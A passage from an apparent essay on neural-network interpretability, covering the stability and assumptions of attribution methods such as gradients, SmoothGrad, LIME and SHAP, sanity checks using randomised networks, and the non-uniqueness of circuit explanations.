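An advantage of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's approach is that it requires two functions with nearly equal outputs everywhere to get nearly equal scores. This condition excludes the gradient and Integrated Gradients, whose scores changed greatly when the tiny ripple was added. They also show that every linear method that meets the condition is a weighted average of the function's outputs, with weights that may be negative, and that each method corresponds to exactly one set of weights per feature and input. Choosing among these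 methods therefore means choosing the weights. If the right features are already known for some model, one can look for weights that recover them, as they do for linear models. Without such a reference, the user has to decide which weights to use.

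## Can an attribution be both stable and useful?

Hadamard's third condition is stability, which means that a small change in the data should change the solution only slightly. For attributions, the data include the input. A doctor would expect matching heat maps for two scans that differ only by a little sensor noise and get the same diagnosis from the network, but several popular methods often produce different ones. For some networks, no attribution method can both keep its scores stable and give every user workable advice.

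### Why gradients jump

Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, its gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the edge between two pieces. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). At (1.001, 1), the output is 1.001, and very small changes to the input affect it only through x₁. At (1, 1.001), the output is also 1.001, but such changes affect it only through x₂. The table gives each method's scores for x₁ and x₂, using the baseline (0, 0) where a method needs one. SmoothGrad's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

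| Method | Scores at (1.001, 1) | Scores at (1, 1.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.001, 0) | (0, 1.001) |
| Shapley values | (0.501, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.501) |
| SmoothGrad | (0.503, 0.497) | (0.497, 0.503) |

Integrated Gradients jumps because the straight path from the baseline stays within one piece. The Shapley values barely move. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that, for any function whose slope never exceeds L, if absent features take baseline values, moving the input by a distance r moves the list of Shapley values by at most 2√d·L·r, where d is the number of features. The bound is weak for images, since 2√d is about 450 for 50,000 pixels.

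In a real network, the gradient can change a great deal over tiny distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) tracked the partial derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that two images can look the same and receive the same label, yet have very different attribution maps. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified photographs. Even with random noise, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average at one noise level. That figure probably overstates what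 a viewer would notice, since they also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Deliberately chosen changes did move the highlighted regions.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that altering an input can make its heat map resemble an unrelated target map while the network's output stays almost constant. They demonstrated this for six attribution methods and four network architectures. A heat map is therefore poor evidence if someone with an interest in the result controls the input.

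Both groups trace the problem to curvature. When a smooth function's input moves by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives. For a linear model H is zero, so the gradient never changes. Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric version. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. They prove that

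change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance walked along the surface

In a ReLU network the surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing there. For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs with output 1.001 form a right-angled corner, and the two inputs in the table lie on opposite sides of the corner. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that the gradient's stability in a one-layer model depends on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights, which is a reason to train smoother networks.

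### A jump can be correct

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in these cases the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that the sensitivity does differ. The same is true of max(x₁, x₂), as long as the user is asking about changes smaller than 0.001.

Suppose the user instead cares about changes of about 0.1. Raising either feature by that much raises the output by about 0.1 at both inputs, and lowering either one has almost no effect. For this user, the network behaves in practically the same way at both inputs, so a map that flips between them is misleading. To find out whether a jump in the scores is a fault, one can choose the size of change that matters and run the network with such changes at both inputs. If the network's responses differ, a good explanation should differ too, but if only the scores differ, the method is unstable for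 that purpose. The test is sometimes unnecessary. For example, LIME can give different scores in two runs on the same input because it relies on random samples, so the network can't be the cause.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose criteria for robust explanations. A method should give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases, and different methods with the same goal should agree. Distinct explanations matter because some tiny changes to an input drastically alter a network's prediction. A method that met only the similarity requirement could give the same explanation before and after such a change, concealing the network's weakness.

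These criteria depend heavily on what counts as similar, which Schuster and Boge leave to context. If similarity means nearly the same input and output, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) fails the first requirement for two nearby points on either side of x₁ = x₂, although it is correct at both. A fair test would also have to compare how the network responds near each input.

Scoring methods on stability alone has odd results. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a reliability index,

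1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average change in an explanation under small, ordinary disturbances such as input noise, duplicated features or a minor update to the model. A method that returned the same scores for every input would get a perfect 1 for input noise. In their benchmark, statistical measures such as mutual information were consistently more reliable than gradient-based and Shapley-based methods. But mutual information measures how strongly a feature and the output are associated across a whole dataset, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain individual decisions.

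A separate problem is that when features are correlated, the same method can rank them differently in two equivalent models, even for the same input (*The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026).

### Advice that cannot be continuous

Changing the formula can sometimes make an attribution stable. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) jumps, but Shapley values for the same function do not. However, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some functions, no formula is both stable and useful to people who want to know how to change a decision.

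Suppose a user has input x, can change it by a distance of at most δ, and wants a certain result, such as acceptance. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that works whenever one is within reach:

φ(x) = α·(y − x), for some α > 0 and some reachable y that achieves the goal

This is a weak requirement. The scores can have any size and point in any direction that succeeds, and if no change within reach would succeed, they can be anything. The other property, continuity, means that φ(x) does not jump as x varies. It is also a weak requirement, since a continuous score can still change very quickly.

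The theorem states that there is always a continuous model for which no attribution is both stable and useful. This holds for any reach δ and, under mild conditions, for any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change.

An example with one feature, x, shows why an attribution can't always be both stable and useful. Suppose a lender accepts applicants when |x| is at least 1, and nobody can change x by more than 1. An applicant between 0 and 1 can reach 1 but not −1, so the score must be positive to indicate that x should increase. Between −1 and 0, it must be negative to indicate that x should decrease. If the score is continuous, it must therefore equal zero at 0. An applicant at 0 then gets no direction from the score, even though moving 1 in either direction would lead to acceptance.

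This example depends on the limit on how far applicants can move. If they could move by 2 or more, "go right" would work for everyone, and a constant score of 1 would have both properties. If they could move by only 0.5, applicants near 0 could not get accepted, so a score of zero there would do no harm. With a limit of 1.5, both directions work between −0.5 and 0.5, and a continuous score has to be zero somewhere in that interval, though the designer can choose where.

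The theorem guarantees only one troublesome model for each reach and goal, but Fokkema and colleagues argue that such models are common, because the same conflict arises whenever some users must go left, others must go right, and some in between can do either. A linear model with one squared feature can be enough to cause this conflict.

SmoothGrad fails in this way on f(x) = x². The gradient is 2x, and averaging it over symmetric noise of any level still gives 2x. The score at x = 0 is therefore zero, although a user could raise the output by moving in either direction. Integrated Gradients can point the wrong way. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with baseline 0, its score at x = 1 is about −0.63. A user who wants to lower the output and reads this as "reduce x" would raise the output instead, unless they could move x below −1.

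Fokkema and colleagues also describe an automatic check on passport-style photographs. The check accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. One rejected picture would have passed with a darker background. But the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score, and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one. None of these scores would help the user get the picture accepted.

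### Ways around the theorem

One option is to report every direction that works instead of choosing one, similar to reporting a whole equivalence class of circuits. In the lending example with a reach of 1.5, an applicant at 0.2 would see "left or right" and an applicant at 0.6 would see only "right". A small change in x can still remove an option from the list, but it can't turn "only left" into "only right". Fokkema and colleagues offer this approach as a preliminary idea. With thousands of features, the set of directions could be hard to compute or read.

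Another option is to restrict the model. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region, then every applicant has exactly one nearest accepted point. Fokkema and colleagues prove that an attribution pointing to it is both continuous and recourse sensitive. Linear models meet this condition, but the model in the lending example does not, because its accepted region has a gap in the middle. Fokkema and colleagues consider the condition too restrictive for most practical models.

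Changing the features may be more practical. In the photograph example, "increase the contrast" is stable advice that works for every rejected picture, provided the user can change it enough. The user still has to decide whether to lighten or darken the background, but that choice no longer has to come from the explanation.

A designer can also accept the jump. When the reach is 1.5, the switch from "left" to "right" can go at 0, where both answers are correct. An applicant whose true position is −0.1 but is recorded as 0.1 would be told to go right, which would still work. Two nearly identical applicants would get opposite advice, which might look arbitrary, but neither would be misled. Fokkema and colleagues agree that recourse should take priority over stability when the two conflict. But they warn that many users may be close to a jump even when the jumps themselves occupy almost no space.

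### The same bargain in imaging

Researchers who reconstruct medical images face a related choice between accuracy and stability. A scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the data. The traditional remedy, sparse regularisation, favours images that a few basic patterns can describe. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) shows that a neural network can sometimes be more accurate, but that the more it improves on sparse regularisation, the less stable it becomes.

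In the earlier pair of equations, the solutions (1, 1) and (0, 2) produce almost identical data, so any method that recovers both correctly must be unstable. A reconstruction network becomes unstable for the same reason when it learns to recover two different images that produce almost the same scanner data. Small disturbances, sometimes even random noise, can then create details in the image that are not in the patient.

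In both medical imaging and neural network attribution, two similar cases can have very different correct answers. A scanner loses information about the patient, whereas anyone who can run the network can check whether a sudden change in an attribution is real.

### Stability through smoothing

Smoothing makes attributions more stable, much as a regulariser stabilises an inverse problem. SmoothGrad computes

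(1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

where the εₖ are n random samples of noise. As n grows, this approaches the gradient of a different function, whose value at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad thus gives a correct explanation of a blurred version of the network.

The noise level determines how blurred that version is, so it has the same role as λ in Tikhonov's method. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range generally looked best, though the ideal level varied from image to image. They also admitted that the speckle in an unsmoothed map might accurately show how the network decides.

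Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) find evidence for that possibility in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They link the fine grain in gradient maps to sharp transitions in the network itself, and find that networks with smoother activation functions produce smoother maps. They call the difference between explanations of the original and smoothed functions the "explanation gap", and propose measuring it so that users know how much smoothing has removed.

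Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, describe a result that smoothing can improve stability without making an attribution less faithful. The measure of faithfulness is infidelity, the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes under a chosen set of perturbations. The two findings are compatible because smoothing can reduce infidelity for larger perturbations and increase it for very small ones. For example, if one feature of max(x₁, x₂) is raised or lowered at a time by 0.1 from the point (1.001, 1), the gradient's infidelity is about 0.005 and SmoothGrad's is about half that. With perturbations of 0.0005, the gradient's predictions are exact, while SmoothGrad's are off by about half the size of the perturbation.

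A newer method makes the compromise adjustable. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow a path from the baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does. At each step they divide the change in output among the features, giving feature i the share

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is its partial derivative and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the credit to the features with the steepest gradients. A very high one gives every feature the same share, which is perfectly uninformative.

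Myana and colleagues split the change in an attribution into two parts. One comes from changes in how the output moves along the path, and the other from changes in the shares. Raising τ lowers their bound on the second part without affecting their bound on the first. This helps when changes in the shares are noise, but they can also be real. In the max example, the output rises in the same way along the paths to (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001), so the whole difference between the attributions comes from the shares and reflects a real switch from x₁ to x₂. At τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, the method understates this switch, giving scores of about (0.58, 0.42) at the first input and the reverse at the second.

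On image classifiers, Myana and colleagues report stability about 47 times better on average than the next-best method, with similar results on tests of faithfulness. The 47-fold figure should be read with care, because two of their three stability measures use the absolute size of the change in scores, so dividing every score by 100 would improve them a hundredfold. On the third, which adjusts for the size of the scores, their method still beat the next-best one, by a factor of about 1.4 to 13 across six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They caution that stability does not guarantee faithfulness, and they chose τ by experiment because their theory doesn't determine the best value.

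Other researchers try to guarantee that an attribution is stable. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give probabilistic guarantees and find that mild smoothing of the classifier balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing earlier certificates required. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, simplify and smooth an attribution map until they can certify that a pixel's importance will hold under any change to the input below a stated size. Their procedure works with any attribution method, and they tested it on 12. Two methods that disagree may therefore both produce maps that are certified as stable.

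## How much of an explanation comes from the method's assumptions?

Two methods can explain the same decision differently even when both are stable and have complete access to the network. Since the network is the same, the difference must come from the methods. Each method involves choices that the network does not determine, such as which inputs count as nearby, what an absent feature looks like, and how simple the explanation should be. These choices serve the same purpose as Tikhonov's penalty in the pair of equations.

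### Penalties as beliefs

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers before any evidence comes in. Write x for the unknown and y for the data. Bayes' rule then gives

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of each side turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x | y) = −log p(y | x) − log p(x) + constant

The first term on the right is large when x fits the data badly, and the second is large when x is implausible under the prior. The most probable x therefore minimises the misfit plus a penalty equal to minus the log of the prior.

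Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each unknown follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Multiplying through by 2σ² then gives Tikhonov's formula with λ = σ²/τ². The earlier choice of λ = 0.01 amounts to assuming that the unknowns are typically ten times as large as the errors. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, write that using a squared penalty means assuming every coefficient is centred at zero, which they call a statement of ignorance rather than knowledge. A penalty on absolute values corresponds to a different prior, the double-exponential distribution, as *Regularized Laplacian Estimation and Fast Eigenvector Approximation* (2011) explains. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero.

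This match between penalties and priors holds for the most probable answer, but it is less direct for the average answer, which minimises the expected squared error. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, studies removing Gaussian noise from a signal. For any one noise level, some penalty reproduces the average. But if the prior is confined to a bounded region and allows more than one value, no single penalty reproduces the average at two noise levels. The same penalised answer can also be the most probable answer under one prior and the average under another, according to *Bayesian l0-regularized Least Squares* (2017). So we can't infer someone's exact prior from their penalty, although we can see which answers it favours.

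### One model, several explanations

Suppose a model computes 2·x₁, and x₁ = x₂ in all the data, perhaps because a database stores the same measurement under two names. Someone who can't see the formula fits a surrogate, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. When both features equal t, the surrogate outputs (w₁ + w₂)·t, so every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. The table gives the values of three penalties for some of these pairs.

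| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Sum of squares | Number of non-zero weights | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The squared penalty picks (1, 1), which suggests that the features matter equally, although the model ignores x₂. Counting non-zero weights leaves a tie between the correct answer, (2, 0), and its opposite, (0, 2). The absolute-value penalty rules out (3, −1) but leaves all the non-negative splits tied, each with a penalty of 2.

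Reporting the whole posterior distribution instead of its peak would reveal the problem. Under the prior that matches the squared penalty, perfect data determine the sum of the weights, but w₁ still has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71τ, no matter how many examples there are.

Only inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ can show which surrogate matches the model. At (1, 0) the model outputs 2, while the surrogates with weights (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict 1 and 0. But a network may never have trained on such inputs, and it could behave strangely on them. For example, 2x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)² gives the same outputs as 2x₁ on all the data, but it outputs 7 at (1, 0) and 5 at (0, 1), and no surrogate whose weights sum to 2 matches both.

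Whether to query such inputs depends on what the explanation is for. If the two features are copies of one database entry and always will be, how the explanation divides credit between them has no practical consequences. If they are readings from two sensors, one of which may fail, the division matters a great deal.

### What LIME assumes

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out how LIME chooses its simple model of a classifier near one input. It looks for the surrogate g that minimises

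Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output on an altered copy z of the input, π(z) is a weight that falls as z gets further from the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches and greys out some of them. Ω allows at most K patches to have non-zero weights in g. Finding the best K exactly is too slow, so LIME selects K patches using an absolute-value penalty on their weights, then refits those weights without the penalty.

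This design assumes that grey means "absent" and that patches are the right units of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example where the second assumption fails. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of patches can explain why.

The width of the neighbourhood can even change the sign of a score. For example, if we fit a straight line to f(x) = x³ − x using inputs spread evenly around x = 0, the best fit has a slope of about −0.99 for inputs within 0.1 of zero and +1.4 for inputs within 2 of zero.

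*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME's default version for tabular data. This version splits each feature into four ranges and draws new values for each feature independently, even when features are highly correlated. It therefore queries the model on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. The paper proves that, given enough samples, this version ignores features the model doesn't use, so it would correctly give x₂ a score of zero.

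The default version also has a squared penalty, but this makes almost no difference, because the misfit on 5,000 samples swamps it. The neighbourhood matters more. If a sample falls in a different range from the original on k of the d features, its default weight is

exp(−k / (1.5·d))

Even a sample that differs from the input on every feature gets exp(−2/3), or 51 per cent, of the full weight, so the default explanation is much less local than LIME's name (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that a feature's score can fall to zero at certain neighbourhood widths.

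### What counts as absent

Integrated Gradients and SHAP use a baseline to represent absence. With an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero because they match the baseline, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. SHAP's scores for duplicated features depend on how it defines absence. If it infers absent features from the ones present, it splits the credit equally between the duplicates, as the squared penalty did.

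The usual tests for comparing attribution methods also need a baseline. The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first, using baseline values, and ranks methods by how fast the model's output falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier in *Back to the Baseline*, and found that the ranking depended heavily on the baseline used.

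They prove that this happens even for linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, Integrated Gradients is among the optimal methods, but if it adds uniform noise to them, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. Zeroing a feature changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times its value, whereas adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise. If two features have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 1 and 5, zeroing the second changes the output more than zeroing the first, but adding the same noise to each changes the output more for the first.

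Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove information without producing images unlike any the network normally sees. None of the existing baselines they tested met both requirements. They built a new baseline for each network by searching for images that leave its second-to-last layer inactive, and these baselines balanced the two requirements better.

### Masks and synthetic images

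Some methods search for an explanation directly. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for a small region of an image whose removal sharply lowers the network's score for a class. In simplified form, they choose a mask that minimises

class score after removal + λ₁ · (size of the region) + λ₂ · (roughness of the mask)

The roughness term is a version of total variation, which Nelsen and Yang list among the classical regularisers for inverse problems. Without such a restriction, the search can find scattered specks that exploit quirks of the network. But the term can also add pixels that don't affect the network's output.

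Suppose a network uses only the first, third and fifth pixels in a row of five, and the mask must remove all three. The method adds a size penalty of a for each pixel removed and a roughness penalty of b for each change between neighbours. The exact mask has a total penalty of 3a + 4b, while a solid block of five has a penalty of 5a. If b is more than half of a, the method returns the solid block. Putting the second and fourth pixels back exposes the error, because the output doesn't change.

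Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) study an inverse problem in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They record a network's activations for a photograph, then search for an image that produces nearly the same activations. Because layers discard information, many images can match, including some that look nothing like photographs. They therefore penalise extreme pixel values and roughness, so a smooth patch in the reconstruction may come from the activations or from the penalty on roughness.

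Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, without starting from a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that an unconstrained search tends to produce noisy, high-frequency patterns. They discuss remedies such as penalising fine detail, requiring the image to keep activating the neuron when slightly shifted or rotated, and using a learned model of natural images as a prior. The learned prior gives the most realistic pictures, but they warn that it can be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. For example, if a neuron responds to stripes, a strong enough prior could produce a picture of a whole zebra.

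### Changing the prior

The simplest way to find out what a method contributed to an explanation is to change the method's assumptions and see how the explanation changes. In the duplicated-feature example, penalising the squared distance from (2, 0) instead of (0, 0) changes the answer from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Penalising the squared distance from (0, 2) changes it to (0, 2). The weights sum to 2 every time, so the data determine the sum, and the prior determines how it is split between the two features.

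Testing how much an explanation depends on the penalty requires varying both its strength and its kind. *Regularizing Bayesian Predictive Regressions* (2016) notes that the series of answers produced by varying the strength can serve as a check on sensitivity to the prior. But a squared penalty centred on zero gives x₁ and x₂ equal weights at every strength, so that check alone would make the equal split look robust.

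### Running the method on a random network

Another option is a null test, which runs the method on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. If the method returns much the same explanation, the mechanism cannot have produced it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise labels unrelated to the images.

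The gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomized. Its maps did change on networks trained with shuffled labels, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the Integrated Gradients explanation for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The formula multiplies an average gradient by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

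Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces pictures strikingly similar to saliency maps. They attribute part of the resemblance to the network's architecture. In a one-layer convolutional network, which slides the same small filter across the image, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges. The architecture therefore acts as a prior even before training.

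Later work weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that an image from the handwritten-digit dataset contains only the digit, so reasonable maps for a trained and a random network could both highlight it. They added shapes to the images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shapes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so the revised test gave no reason to prefer either method.

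In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the size of the change as a score. Two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that returned noise would get an excellent score. Guided Backpropagation did badly on this test but clearly beat the gradient when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

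Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. I would therefore use the test to catch methods whose maps don't depend on the weights, but not to rank the others.

### How good is the random network?

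*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends null tests to probes. In its film-review experiment, a probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance using activations from a BERT language model with random weights. This is possible because random layers still give different words different activations, which a probe can use to learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

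Beating chance is therefore too low a standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with B random ones, using the same method and the same measure of success, such as the probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If four of them do, p is 5/21, or about 0.24.

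Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random networks at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since the word embeddings already contain much of it, as they did for latitude and longitude.

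The choice of null also matters. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares each network trained to solve a physics equation with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. It rejects the common alternative of shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time. Shuffling destroys smoothness, so any smooth concept would pass the test easily, whether or not the network learned it in training.

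### What passing does not show

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition for an explanation method. The duplicated features show that passing it is not sufficient. If a random model computes a·x₁ + b·x₂, the squared penalty gives both features a weight of (a + b)/2. These weights change with a + b, so the method passes the test. It still gives weights of (1, 1) for a model that computes 2·x₁.

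A null test rules out one rival explanation, that training made no difference, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations that fit the trained network equally well. In the toy network with two redundant nodes, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B could both easily beat circuits from random networks.

### When a prior is legitimate

Every method needs some assumption to go beyond the evidence. In the duplicated-feature example, the data support only w₁ + w₂ = 2, so a method without assumptions could conclude nothing further. Scientists face the same problem whenever they generalise. Langseth and colleagues point out that data from one population cannot show which patterns will hold in another, so that information has to come from outside that data.

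They also show how to test a prior. They asked language models to suggest coefficients for prediction problems, and used a penalty that pulled the fitted coefficients towards these suggestions instead of towards zero. This reduced prediction error on new populations in four of five datasets, by up to 7.9 per cent. They then tried placebo priors, reassigning the suggested values to the wrong features or flipping their signs at random. The comparison showed that the benefit came from the prior's information about each feature, and not merely from pulling towards something other than zero.

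Priors about networks can also be justified. If a linear model starts with both weights at zero and trains by gradient descent on duplicated features, each step changes the two weights equally, so training ends at (1, 1). The squared penalty therefore gives the right answer for models with that history, but not for a model that computes 2·x₁, which must have a different one. Researchers can test such a prior by building networks whose workings they know and counting how often the method recovers those workings.

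*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise accepts a preference for simple explanations as a legitimate prior, though it may not settle on one.

LIME's limit of K patches needs a different justification, because it isn't an assumption about the network. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, so a list of ten patches doesn't imply that the network used only ten. They also suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the network on the sampled inputs and showing the user the result, which indicates how much accuracy the surrogate loses by using so few patches.

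## Does a network contain one circuit for a behaviour, or many?

A circuit explanation is a stronger claim than an attribution because it specifies which components inside the network produce a behaviour and how they connect. Researchers can intervene on any part of the network, which gives them much more evidence than a list of input scores, but they also have many more candidates to consider. GPT-2 small, a language model that circuit researchers often study, has about 32,500 connections between its components, and any subset of them could be a circuit.

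### How researchers find a circuit

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, study a simple copying task. The prompt contains a run of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the same run again, as in "apple river stone cloud … apple river stone". The model should continue with "cloud". To find out which components matter, researchers use activation patching, which takes three runs:

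1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with random words in place of the second "apple river stone", so that nothing points to "cloud".
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run.

If the model no longer predicts "cloud" in the third run, the prediction depended on that component. Researchers can also patch from the original run into the corrupted one to see whether restoring a single component brings "cloud" back.

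An algorithm called ACDC automates the search by testing edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. It patches the edges one at a time, and if patching an edge changes the output probabilities by less than a threshold τ, it leaves that edge corrupted for the rest of the search. The remaining edges form the circuit. Testing each edge is slow on a graph with 80,000 edges, so faster methods estimate an edge's effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the edge's original and corrupted activations.

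The last step is to score the circuit's faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit corrupted, and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with everything corrupted, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. Researchers generally accept a circuit that scores at least 0.8.

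Nothing in this procedure checks whether a different set of edges would score equally well.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made that check by training networks small enough for them to try every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

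They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with all the other neurons and connections removed. They called a subnetwork a perfect circuit if it still computed XOR without error, and they found 85 of them.

They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. Each choice limits which gates will fit the neurons in the next layer, but many combinations remain consistent all the way to the output. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

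Their other search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry it out. They tested each proposed match by replacing activations with their values from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings to neurons, not counting any mapping nested inside a larger one. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

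Some of these differences are smaller than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list full results for another XOR network, in which four of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect mappings. One of the four amounts to "not both, and at least one", and another to "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1 and which as 0. Anyone who regards that swap as harmless would count the two as one explanation.

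Using two-valued gates also inflates the count. In one circuit from that network, the same neuron can be read as NAND (true unless both inputs are on) or as NOR (true only when both are off), depending on where the line between true and false is drawn. The neuron distinguishes three cases (neither input on, one on, or both on), and a two-valued label has to merge two of them. If the search had allowed three-valued variables, "the number of inputs that are on" would have described the neuron without requiring a choice between NAND and NOR.

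Even generous merging would leave a lot of ambiguity. For example, two different neurons in the same network can each serve as the OR in the first formula.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many more networks, and the counts depended on the network's size and on what it had learned:

- When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping.
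- When a network learned several logic gates at once, both counts fell as the number of gates rose to four. Beyond four there was no significant change.
- Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.
- Some untrained networks happened to compute a logic gate, and these had multiple explanations too.

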